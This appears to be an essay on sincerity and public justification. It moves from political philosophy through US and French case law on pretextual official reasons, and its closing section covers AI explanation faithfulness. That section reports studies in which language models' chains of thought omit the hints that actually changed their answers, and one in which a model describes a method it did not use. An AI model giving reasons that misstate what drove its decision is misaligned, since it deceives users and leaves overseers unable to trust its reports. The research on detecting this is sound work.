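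Elster's mechanism therefore works only if the townspeople remember the rule about the third step, notice that the warehouse is still open, and can punish the ruler, for example by voting him out. They must also care more about fairness than about their own side winning, and the ruler must make his decisions where they can see him. Naurin warns that openness can drive the real decisions elsewhere. He quotes Margot Wallström, then a vice-president of the European Commission, who said that after the EU's Council of Ministers became more open, the important compromises moved to lunches and dinners. Pitseys, in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*, studies Belgium's constitutional reform of 2010–2011 and concludes that publicity can harm deliberation, but that nobody can prove it does more harm than secrecy.

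Even when all these conditions hold, Elster compares the hypocrite only with someone who pursues the same selfish aims openly. A ruler who believed in the flood argument would not need anyone to point out his brother's warehouse. Elster's argument is a good reason to make rulers offer public reasons even if we doubt their sincerity, but not a reason for rulers to be insincere.

### Do citizens care too much about sincerity?

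Markovits (2006), in *The Trouble with Being Earnest*, argues that looking for sincere politicians can make political debate worse. Senator John McCain, for example, presented himself as a plain speaker in his 2000 campaign for the US presidency by travelling in a bus called the "Straight Talk Express". Markovits thinks that plain speaking is a learned style, and she calls its extreme forms hyper-sincerity. Speakers who claim to use no rhetoric imply that they see the world as it is. Listeners who trust their honesty then tend to accept their factual claims too, and anyone who questions those claims seems to be calling them liars. Listeners also distrust people who joke, tell stories or show anger, many of whom belong to groups long excluded from politics.

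She also thinks the demand for sincerity oversimplifies people's motives. Someone may support an environmental regulation because it is right, and also because a relative will earn money from its enforcement. Both motives are real, but listeners who hear about the money have trouble believing in the other one. Markovits follows the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that people's motives are hidden even from themselves and warned that the hunt for hypocrites had contributed to the Terror in revolutionary France. Markovits thinks citizens should instead judge what politicians say and do by its factual truth, its consistency and the ethical outlook it reveals.

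This is sensible advice for the townspeople, who can check the river more easily than the ruler's mind. But it doesn't show that the ruler is allowed to be insincere, since people can have duties that others can't enforce. Markovits also goes too far in separating consistency from motive. She wants citizens to notice when words and deeds conflict without treating the conflict as evidence of motive. But if the ruler has closed five halls and his opponents used all five, the townspeople need to infer his motive to guess which hall he will close next.

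Kang (2003) defends insincerity more directly in *The Case for Insincerity*. He asks whether religious citizens may offer secular reasons that they do not sincerely accept as consistent with their religion. He sorts the objections of Audi, Rawls and others into two groups. Some critics say insincerity leads to bad results such as alienation or civil strife. Others say it is unfair, because equal respect entitles people to a rational justification for coercive laws. Kang replies that sincerity is at best irrelevant to both concerns and at worst harmful, because some worldviews conflict so deeply that discussing them openly does not help. His argument rests on a picture of how politics works in practice, and he says he does not offer hard empirical evidence.

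He may be right that openness sometimes makes conflict worse. If a woman opposes a new tavern because she thinks drinking is sinful, a debate about sin will probably not improve relations with her neighbours. She could talk about noise instead, and they could judge for themselves whether it would be a problem. If she thinks the noise is a sufficient reason, she can say so sincerely and leave sin out of it. But if she thinks the tavern would be quiet and complains about noise anyway, she is misleading her neighbours about something they want to discuss. So the risk of conflict is a better argument for keeping quiet about some of one's reasons than for asserting reasons one rejects.

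### From Plato's lottery to Government House

Elster's hypocrite does good only because other people are suspicious, whereas the second defence concerns a benevolent ruler whose plan works only if nobody suspects anything.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that rulers may use lies for the good of the city, as doctors use drugs. He proposes telling the citizens that they were formed inside the earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. This "noble lie" is meant to make people care for the city and accept their place in it. Socrates hopes that even the rulers will come to believe it. Rulers who believed it would be sincere when they repeated it, though the city would still depend on a falsehood.

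A less famous passage is closer to the market example. The rulers want the best men and women to have the most children, so they hold lotteries for marriage partners and secretly fix the draw. Those who lose blame their luck. The rulers knowingly offer chance as the reason for the matches when the operative reason is breeding.

Plato did not think that everyone was equally entitled to rule or to an explanation. The nineteenth-century English philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar conclusion from a more egalitarian starting point. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's equally. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argues that an act may be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. People who learn of an act may copy it in unsuitable circumstances or lose respect for a useful rule, and secrecy prevents these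 harms. Sidgwick adds that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, presumably because many people would use it as an excuse.

The benevolent ruler could reason in the same way. If he says he is closing the market to improve people's characters, they will resent him and haggle at home. If he blames the floods, they will go home and take up singing. On Sidgwick's view, the closure might then be right only because its purpose is secret.

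Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982), he and the economist Amartya Sen describe it as a system in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. Part of the objection is that even governors who made people happy would be treating those people's beliefs as something to manage, and would not expect to have to justify themselves to the people they governed. Utilitarians can reply that they should condemn colonial governments too, because those governments caused a great deal of misery, but this does not answer that part of the objection.

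### Can secrecy make an act right?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialism is the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. They discuss a surgeon about to perform delicate brain surgery on a patient. Four other patients will die unless they receive organs, and this patient would be a perfect donor. The surgeon can save the four by deliberately making a fatal mistake. But if people found out, they would stop trusting hospitals, and many more might die.

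Most people find the idea appalling, and critics treat this as evidence against consequentialism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think secrecy helps explain the reaction. It is good that people condemn surgeons who kill their patients, even if secretly killing a patient could be right in a rare case. We can therefore disapprove of some of consequentialism's implications and still accept the theory.

Brad Hooker replies in *Publicity in Morality* (2010). As a rule-consequentialist, he judges acts by the moral code that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted it. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) he had already rejected a code with secret exceptions for an elite, calling such duplicity wrong even if it would do the most good. He thinks moral rules must be suitable for people to acknowledge publicly, teach to children, and use to justify their behaviour to one another. A rule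 that permits the surgeon to kill as long as nobody finds out is unsuitable for these purposes.

The two sides disagree about whether morality's purpose is to identify the best act in each situation or to provide a code by which people answer to one another. On the first view, it seems the best act could sometimes be secret, but on the second, a secret rule is hardly a moral rule. Public justification belongs with the second view because it concerns what people can accept about the power others hold over them. A consequentialist could therefore side with Singer about surgeons and with Hooker about governments.

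There are also consequentialist reasons for rulers to avoid such secrecy. The surgeon acts once and alone, whereas a ruler needs clerks and guards and has to keep giving explanations. If each false explanation has an independent 3 per cent chance of exposure, a ruler who gives 30 of them has about a 60 per cent chance of being caught at least once. After that, people may doubt even his true flood warnings. The ruler also decides for himself whether his purpose is benevolent enough to justify the secrecy, and he loses the chance to be corrected by others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept all this, since they claim only that secrecy *can* make an act right, but their argument would then offer little help to actual rulers.

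### Could the ruler announce what he is doing?

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant set out the test that Schwartzman found too weak for judges. It requires only that people *could* announce their principles. For Kant, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim*, the principle on which the agent acts, is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is incompatible with publicity if the agent must keep it secret to succeed, because announcing it would inevitably make everyone resist.

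This is more than a ban on lying. In the introduction to Baiasu and Loriaux's volume, Loriaux notes that Kant recognises a right to tell others untruths, because it is up to them whether to believe them, but treats a lie as a violation of someone's rights when it deprives them of what belongs to them. The traders may disbelieve what the ruler says, but it comes with an order they have to obey, because his guards will move their stalls anyway.

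The test is hard to apply, partly because some secrets are innocent. Food inspectors cannot announce their visits without defeating the purpose, though a town can openly adopt a rule that allows surprise inspections. We therefore have to apply the test to the general rule rather than the particular plan. But wrongdoers can also describe their plans in general terms, and the public would seldom oppose a rule such as "I do whatever I judge to be best for the town".

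Resistance is also a poor guide to injustice. A ruler who secretly feeds a hated minority during a famine might face an uprising if he announced it. Kant tries to exclude such cases by considering only resistance that is universal and foreseeable by reason alone. But to apply this restriction, we need to know what people would be justified in resisting, which is close to what the test was supposed to determine. A maxim can also pass the test and still be unjust, as Kant admits, because a ruler too powerful for resistance to matter has no need to hide his plans.

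The results for case B, in which the flood risk really justifies closing the market, depend on how we describe the ruler's maxim. In the table, we assume that the ruler is strong enough to enforce an unpopular order but not to ignore a revolt.

| Maxim | Benevolent ruler | Self-serving ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Close markets that coarsen people, or markets where opponents meet | Probably passes: people grumble, but the haggling stops | Fails: opponents arrange to meet elsewhere, and anyone who might one day oppose the ruler has reason to resist |
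| Do the same, and tell people it is because of floods | Fails: nobody believes the explanation | Fails: nobody believes the explanation |
| Act for private reasons whenever a sufficient public reason supports the same order | Probably passes: the flood argument is still sound | Probably passes: the flood argument is still sound |

The maxim in the middle row describes case B best if the ruler wants people to think he is closing the market because of the floods. The benevolent ruler and the self-serving one then both fail Kant's test, because both rely on a false explanation that would stop working if people knew it was false. Without the false explanation, probably only the self-serving ruler fails. Kant would still have objected to the benevolent ruler on other grounds. In a 1793 essay on theory and practice, he wrote that the greatest despotism imaginable is a government that treats its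 subjects like children and decides for them how they should be happy.

A ruler can easily avoid the test by adopting the maxim in the last row. He announces in advance that he will sometimes have private reasons, and gives a sound public reason each time. The townspeople might tolerate this for one market. But if they thought about the 40 dangerous meeting places, they would see that the maxim lets him choose which ones to close according to who uses them, and they might well resist.

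### Principles that everyone can know

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls requires people choosing principles for their basic institutions to treat those principles as ones that everyone will know and accept. This publicity condition does not depend on guesses about resistance. Rawls uses it against utilitarians who would try to increase average happiness by teaching the public to follow some other principle, since the condition allows utilitarianism to govern a society only if its members know that it does.

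In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls goes further, arguing that citizens should know the principles of justice that regulate their institutions and the general beliefs that support those principles. The full justification should also be available to anyone who wants to study it. His two reasons are that the state enforces these institutions by coercion and that growing up under them influences what people want and how they see themselves. People should be able to find out what has shaped them, and a just society should not need to keep them under an illusion.

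Plato's city and a government that secretly follows Sidgwick both fail this condition, whether or not the citizens would revolt or the rulers could defeat them. Both rulers in the market example fail it too, because neither a secret policy of improving people nor a secret policy of weakening the opposition could be part of the public basis of the town's institutions.

However, Rawls's condition applies to basic institutions, not to a single order such as closing a market. A ruler could hold office under a constitution that everyone knows and accepts and still hide his reason for a particular order. The condition becomes relevant if he does this regularly. If he orders dozens of closures for the same hidden reason, that reason becomes one of the rules by which the town is governed, even though it is not in the town's constitution.

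## How do courts treat officials whose stated reasons are not the real ones?

A trader who suspects that the ruler hid his real reason can challenge the order in court. Courts in the United States have no single rule for such cases. How far they look behind a stated reason depends on who made the decision, what it affects and what the hidden motive may have been.

### When any conceivable reason will do

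US judges are most lenient with legislatures. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a federal law that exempted some cable television systems from local licensing, but only if the buildings they served had a single owner. An appeals court asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administered the law, to justify this condition. The FCC replied that it knew of no justification beyond those one of the judges had suggested. The Supreme Court upheld the law anyway and supplied reasons of its own. For example, a single landlord might bargain with the television company for all the tenants, who would then need less protection.

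The justices thought it "constitutionally irrelevant" whether this reason had motivated Congress. Courts apply this test, known as rational basis review, to ordinary social and economic laws that do not restrict basic rights or classify people by characteristics such as race. The reason need not be true, as long as someone could plausibly argue for it. The public justification principle is stricter because it requires a reason that is actually sufficient. If an elected council in the riverside town closed the market by such a law, the closure might survive in court even in case D, where the danger is too small to justify it. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in *Beach* but called the test "tantamount to no review at all".

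The Supreme Court has occasionally looked beyond the government's stated reasons. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), it struck down a law denying food stamps to households of unrelated people. The government said the law prevented fraud, but the congressional record suggested that its supporters wanted to exclude "hippies". The Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group cannot justify a law.

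Judges demand much more of a state's stated reasons when a law treats men and women differently. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state argued that its all-male military college added variety to higher education. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the justification must be genuine and not invented for the lawsuit. Virginia lost partly because it could not show that it had kept women out for the sake of variety, which it would not have had to show under rational basis review.

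### The reasons an agency gave

Government agencies have to defend their decisions on the grounds they gave at the time. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC relied on earlier court decisions about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court held that those decisions did not support the refusal. The Court would not uphold the order on grounds the SEC had not given, even if better ones existed. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

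In the 1943 opinion, the Court acknowledged that appeals judges uphold a correct ruling even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason for it. But Congress had left the policy choice to the SEC, and judges who supplied a new reason would have been making that choice themselves.

Under the *Chenery* rule, courts judge an agency's decision by its stated reasons, without checking whether those reasons are real, and can reject the decision if the reasons are poor. In August 2026 a federal judge in Boston, Myong Joun, blocked the US housing department from redirecting grants away from more than 100 groups that fight housing discrimination. Raymond (2026), in *Judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*, reports that the department planned to put $46 million of a $56 million budget into five grants, and that Joun found no reasoned explanation for the change. According to RISMedia's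 *Judge Blocks HUD From Upending Fair Housing Program* (2026), he wrote that the department's claim to be broadening participation "belies credulity". A senior official had told reporters that "the free lunch for activists has ended", which suggests another reason, but Joun could rule against the department without deciding what its real reason was.

### The census question

The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) was a harder case, because a majority of the justices thought the stated reason was good enough. In March 2018 the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids drawing electoral districts in ways that dilute minority votes. The Census Bureau advised against the question. It predicted a 5.1 per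 cent fall in responses from noncitizen households, and expected to get better citizenship data from existing government records. Several states sued, fearing that an undercount would cost them federal money and seats in Congress.

During the lawsuit, the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. The evidence showed that Ross had started working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to request the data, though neither enforces the act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the attorney general. Commerce officials helped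 with the division's letter of request, and the Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the majority opinion. He and four conservative colleagues held that Ross's decision was reasonable on the evidence, since the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the citizenship question and 13.8 million with it. He and the four liberal justices held that the decision still could not stand, because its only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department without ruling that the question itself was unlawful. In July the administration gave up on adding the question, and the Congressional Research Service (2019) thought this had probably ended the remaining challenges.

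This is about as close as a real case comes to cases B and C. Ross's fault was that his stated reason had not motivated him. The Court did not identify his real reason or find that he disbelieved the stated one, so a principle like Schwartzman's, which requires only belief, might not have ruled out what he did. Roberts did not require Ross to disclose everything. He accepted that agencies often have unstated political reasons as well, and that judges should normally not inquire into officials' thinking. But he argued that officials must explain their decisions so that courts and the public can examine genuine reasons, and that accepting contrived ones would defeat this purpose.

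Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three dissenters, objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. In his view, pretext could matter only if the stated reason had played no part, and the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. Ross had even changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau. Thomas predicted that opponents would now attack any controversial decision as a pretext. He cited the FCC's 2015 internet rules, which a dissenting commissioner said the agency had adopted only because President Obama told it to.

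Justice Samuel Alito, also dissenting, thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with Roberts about the pretext, but would have rejected the decision even if Ross had been sincere, because he thought the evidence showed that the question would make both the population count and the citizenship data less accurate.

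Thomas's prediction deserves some weight, since nearly every important decision has political motives that its opponents can point to. But Roberts said that judges rarely see such a full record. An official who is more careful about what he tells his staff, or who gives two reasons instead of one, will be much harder to catch.

### Would the decision have been the same?

Judges have more reason to look for a hidden motive when it is unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court did not always do so. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools in the 1960s after a court held that it could not segregate them. The city said it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Court upheld the closure by five votes to four. The majority thought it futile to strike down a law because of its supporters' motives, since the council could pass it again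 and give better reasons.

By 1977 the Court had moved away from this view. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a school board refused to rehire a teacher because he had phoned a radio station about a dress code for teachers and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected only the call. The Court held that the teacher first had to prove that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without that speech. The Court reasoned that, without this second step, a teacher could be better off than if he had never made the call.

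On the same day, the Court applied a similar test to race in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, where a village had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. Challengers could try to prove a racial motive with evidence of the decision's effects, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure and officials' own statements. The developer failed to prove such a motive, so the village never had to show that it would have refused without one. But in the Alabama voting case of 1985, the state lost because it would not have adopted the provision without the racial motive.

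This *same-decision test* resembles Audi's question of whether an acceptable reason would have been enough alone. The rule in the census case, at least as Thomas understands it, requires only that the stated reason played some part. The table applies both tests to the rulers from the discussion of mixed motives, who close the market if the combined force of their motives reaches 10. It adds the ruler who had already decided to close the market to scatter his opponents when he read the flood report, but who would otherwise have read it and closed the market for safety. All five rulers mention only the flood risk.

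| Ruler | Force of flood risk | Force of wish to scatter opponents | Would he have closed the market without that wish? | Did the flood risk play some part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood risk a makeweight | 4 | 10 | No: order falls | Yes: order stands |
| Both needed | 6 | 6 | No: order falls | Yes: order stands |
| Either enough | 10 | 10 | Yes: order stands | Yes: order stands |
| Only flood risk enough | 10 | 4 | Yes: order stands | Yes: order stands |
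| Flood report unread | 10 once he reads it | 10 | Yes: order stands | No: order falls |

The ruler in case C fails both tests, because flood risk did not influence him and would not have led him to close the market. If the ruler in case B would have acted on the flood risk had he had no opponents, he is like the last ruler in the table. His order then passes the same-decision test, although the reason he gave had no effect on him.

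The same-decision test applies only to motives that the Constitution forbids. It forbids scattering people because of their politics but not acting out of a dislike of haggling, so a benevolent ruler would have to worry only about the census rule. US law can therefore treat the self-serving ruler more harshly than the benevolent one, as most people would. The test also helps with the town's 40 dangerous meeting places. If a ruler closed five that his opponents used and left 30 equally dangerous ones open, he would struggle to prove that he would have closed those five because of the danger alone.

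The burden of proof can also decide the outcome. Once the traders have proved that the ruler wanted to silence his opponents, he loses if the evidence about what he would have done without that motive is evenly balanced. Under Thomas's approach to agencies, judges should presume that officials act in good faith, so the ruler would win.

Prosecutors investigating cost overruns on a building renovation ordered the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to hand over evidence. In March 2026 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, cancelled the orders. He found that their "dominant (if not sole) purpose" was to press the bank's chair, Jerome Powell, to give in to the president or resign, as quoted in CBS News' *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve as part of DOJ's Powell probe*. The prosecutor asked him to reconsider, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve Urges Judge to Be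 Firm Denying DOJ Subpoena* (2026).

Boasberg relied partly on how weak the official justification was. He wrote, as quoted in MLex's *US Fed gets government subpoenas over Powell shut down in court* (2026), that the prosecutors had "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and that their reasons were so weak that they had to be pretexts. He could not have drawn that inference from a reason as respectable as Ross's. Pretext is thus easiest to prove when the decision lacks a good reason, as in case D. In cases B and C the flood argument is sound, so to prove pretext the traders would need the ruler's papers or a clerk willing to talk.

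### A match factory in France

French administrative courts can annul an order for *détournement de pouvoir* (misuse of power), which means using a power for a purpose other than the one the law grants it for. A classic example is the *Pariset* case of 1875, which closely resembles the riverside market. France had made match production a state monopoly and owed compensation to the owners of existing factories. A prefect closed Pariset's factory under his powers over dangerous and unhealthy workplaces, but his purpose was to save the state money. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, annulled the order without having to decide whether the factory was dangerous.

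French courts are more lenient than American courts about reasons that officials give late. Since the *Hallal* decision of 2004, an authority may defend an order in court on a ground it did not originally give. The judges must be satisfied that the new ground justifies the order and that the authority would have made the same decision on that ground. They must also let the other side respond, and the change must not deprive that side of a procedural safeguard. A French ruler whose first reason was legally mistaken could switch to flood risk in the middle of the lawsuit, whereas under *Chenery* an American agency would have to start again. The French rule saves time, but judges must guess whether an official would have made the same decision for a reason he had not mentioned.

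### Do judges owe their own real reasons?

Judges also give reasons for coercive decisions, and legal scholars have argued for decades about whether those reasons must be the real ones. David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argued that candour restrains judges, because statutes and precedents limit them very little if they can write things they do not believe. Shapiro also thought that candour promotes trust and reduces cynicism. Schwartzman quotes Shapiro's admission that he may be defending only a kind of rule-utilitarianism, in which candour is worth insisting on because its small benefits add up.

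Scott Idleman replied in *A Prudential Theory of Judicial Candor* (1995) that judges should weigh candour against other goods, including public confidence in the courts, clear and stable legal doctrine, and good relations among colleagues. Other critics add that a court may need to compromise to win obedience to an unpopular ruling. Stephen Ellmann discusses *Brown v. Board of Education*, the unanimous 1954 decision against school segregation, and concludes that judges may sometimes vote for or express views they do not hold. Martin Shapiro's *Judges as Liars* (1994) takes the most cynical view, arguing that judges have to lie because they make law while claiming only to apply it.

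Later writers have looked for a position between these. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving* (2010), the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen asks whether legal decision-makers who must give reasons must also give sincere ones, and when they may lie. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Richard Fallon distinguishes the minimum candor required of judges, which rules out deliberately misleading readers, from a fuller openness they should aspire to.

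Most of the practical arguments on both sides depend on guesses about how the public and other judges would react. A duty of candour on judges would also be hard to enforce, because litigants cannot question them about how they reached a decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court extended this protection to officials. Lawyers had questioned the secretary of agriculture about how he set certain fees, and the Court said that they should not have, since nobody could question a judge in that way. The comparison is imperfect, because judges hear arguments in public from both sides and usually have no stake in the result, whereas the ruler may have thought up the closure himself and stands to gain from it.

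### Stakes, discretion and the cost of proof

The stakes explain some of the differences between these rules. Judges require genuine reasons for excluding women from a college, but not for licensing cable television. Yet high stakes do not always lead courts to require genuine reasons. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, although Donald Trump had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims. The restrictions kept families apart, but the law gives presidents wide power over who may enter the country, so the majority asked only whether national security could plausibly explain the policy.

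Wide discretion makes judges reluctant to interfere, and Alito thought the choice of census questions was the secretary's alone. But discretion also lets a hidden motive affect the decision. If the town's law required the ruler to close every market below a set flood line, it would hardly matter how he felt about the people who met there, but if the law lets him choose, his real reason determines what happens. Judges may have good grounds to defer to him about how dangerous the river is, but those grounds don't extend to whether he was thinking about the river at all.

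The difficulty of proving an official's real reasons also varies. Congress has 535 voting members, who may support the same law for different reasons, so there may be no single reason behind it. A ruler who decides alone has only his own reasons, but he can keep them to himself. In the census case, the plaintiffs needed thousands of documents and a trial, and the Supreme Court still blocked them from questioning Ross.

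The legal scholar Lawrence Sager argued in 1978 that constitutional duties can require more of officials than courts enforce. On this view, *Beach* governs when judges should uphold a law, not which reasons legislators may act on. A member of Congress who voted for the cable exemption to enrich a friend would still have abused her office, even though no court would strike down the law for that reason.

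## Do AI systems act on the reasons they state?

An AI system that refuses someone a loan can usually also write a reason for the refusal. Many recent systems of this kind are large language models, which developers train first to predict text from an enormous number of examples and then to answer questions and follow instructions. These models can produce a respectable justification for almost any decision, but that justification may not describe what led to the decision. Researchers can study whether it does by making the system decide the same case again with one fact changed, which no court could do with a ruler.

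### Can an AI system be sincere?

Schwartzman defines sincerity by what speakers believe and what they intend to say, so something without beliefs or intentions is neither sincere nor insincere. A parking meter that displays "paid" when nobody has paid is faulty, but it isn't lying. Anyone who calls an AI system insincere therefore needs a view on whether it believes or intends anything.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank can show her the roughly 100,000 numbers that describe her and the millions of calculations that turned them into a score. But it can't tell her whether the problem was her low income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

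Cappelen and Dever ask whether such a system has "contentful reasons", meaning reasons about something, such as Lucie's income, or whether the score is only the result of mathematics. They don't expect the calculations to reveal the answer, because looking at someone's brain cells wouldn't reveal what that person means either. Philosophers often explain what human words mean partly by the speaker's history and connections with the world, and Cappelen and Dever adapt such theories to AI.

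Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start by observing that it answers questions. Answering is an action, they argue, and whoever acts has intentions and goals. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic also knows things about it, and therefore believes them. If this is right, ChatGPT has what it needs to be sincere or insincere.

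Many philosophers would reject the first step. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, finds it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote some paper, but only as a loose way of speaking that saves us from describing the program's internal settings. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be. That gap matters because an intention to say something is half of Schwartzman's definition.

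*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses less demanding definitions of belief and desire. Beliefs are representations of what things are like, and desires are representations of a state to be achieved. The paper finds good reasons to think that many AI systems have both. Following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, it treats the question as largely empirical. A language model might form beliefs simply because they help it predict text.

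Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, their argument shows only that ChatGPT *could* be sincere, since anything with beliefs can also misreport them. They also describe reasons as considerations we can state in favour of our actions. That fits offered reasons well, but such a consideration need not be what led to the action. Finding out whether it did doesn't require settling whether the system has a mind.

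### A test that needs no inner life

Faithfulness is the degree to which an AI system's stated reasons match what caused its output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the reasons seem to a reader. If a bank's system refuses an applicant because of her postcode but writes that her debts are too high, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it is plausible and her debts really are high.

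The basic test changes one factor at a time and watches the decision.

| What researchers change | What should happen if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| A factor that the explanation cites as decisive | The decision changes |
| A factor that the explanation does not cite | The decision stays the same |

Suppose the riverside town uses an AI system to license market stalls, and the system's explanations mention only how exposed each pitch is to flooding. A researcher takes 200 applications and copies each one, adding only a sentence that says the applicant belongs to the opposition party. The system then decides all 400.

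| | Copy that mentions the party: approved | Copy that mentions the party: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original: approved | 104 | 24 |
| Original: refused | 6 | 66 |

The added sentence made no difference in 170 pairs. In the other 30 the decision changed, 24 times against the party member and 6 times in the member's favour, so the approval rate fell from 64 per cent (128 of 200) to 55 per cent (110 of 200). If party membership had no effect, the changes should have gone each way about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 700 times. Suppose also that the explanations mention the party in just 3 of the 30 changed pairs. Then membership influences the system's decisions, and its explanations usually leave this out.

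Counting flips alone would be misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. The researcher should therefore also submit some unaltered applications twice. If 12 of 200 such pairs get different decisions, about 12 of the 30 flips are probably noise. Noise should favour neither side, so it would account for roughly 6 flips each way and leave the 9-point difference unchanged. But about 6 of the 24 refused party members were probably refused because of noise, and the test can't show which ones. This makes the test better evidence of the system's general tendency than of the cause of any one decision.

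For the other half of the test, suppose the researcher takes 100 applications that the system refused, citing flooding, and changes each one to put the pitch on higher ground. If 95 are now approved, flooding mattered as much as the explanations claimed. If only 30 are, something else usually stood in the way. The explanations might still be partly right, because a stall can be both a flood risk and a fire hazard, and removing one problem leaves the other. The same difficulty arose with the ruler who would have closed the market for either of two motives alone.

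*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a variant in which the model itself proposes a small edit to its input that would reverse its decision. The explanation counts as faithful if the model reverses its decision when given the edited input. The paper separately measures how much the edited words overlap with the evidence people consider relevant, because an explanation could match human reasoning and still misdescribe the model's.

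American courts ask much the same question in the same-decision test, but they have to infer the answer from letters and testimony. An investigator with access to an AI system can run the case again without the suspected factor. But the investigator has to think of the right factor to change, whereas the traders already knew that a ruler might dislike his opponents.

### The answer, the written reasoning and the computation

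Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to produce long chains of thought because this improves their results. Users may see only the final answer and a short explanation. The model's internal computation is the arithmetic that produces every word of the reasoning and the answer. Asking whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones can mean comparing the explanation with the chain of thought, or comparing either of them with the internal computation.

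An AI model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, traces how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates the total, another works out its last digit, and combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

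The model's sum was right and its explanation was plausible, but it had used a different method from the one it described. It had presumably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and had separately learned to add. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choices as an outsider would.

### Hints that change the answer

Much of the early evidence comes from giving models a clue unrelated to the merits of a question. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or told them which answer someone supposedly favoured. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested ones, but their chains of thought gave other grounds for them and didn't mention the clue.

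Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed account is not necessarily honest. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a lower range for the same study, 1 to 20 per cent. The rate probably depends a good deal on which hints and models are counted.

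Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints included a user's suggestion, the model's supposed earlier answer and information the model was not supposed to have. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's training and family predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

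This is more encouraging than the figures from 2025, but the numbers depend on how researchers decide whether a chain of thought has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Some differences between models may therefore be smaller than they look, although the choice of method cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between 40 and 90 per cent.

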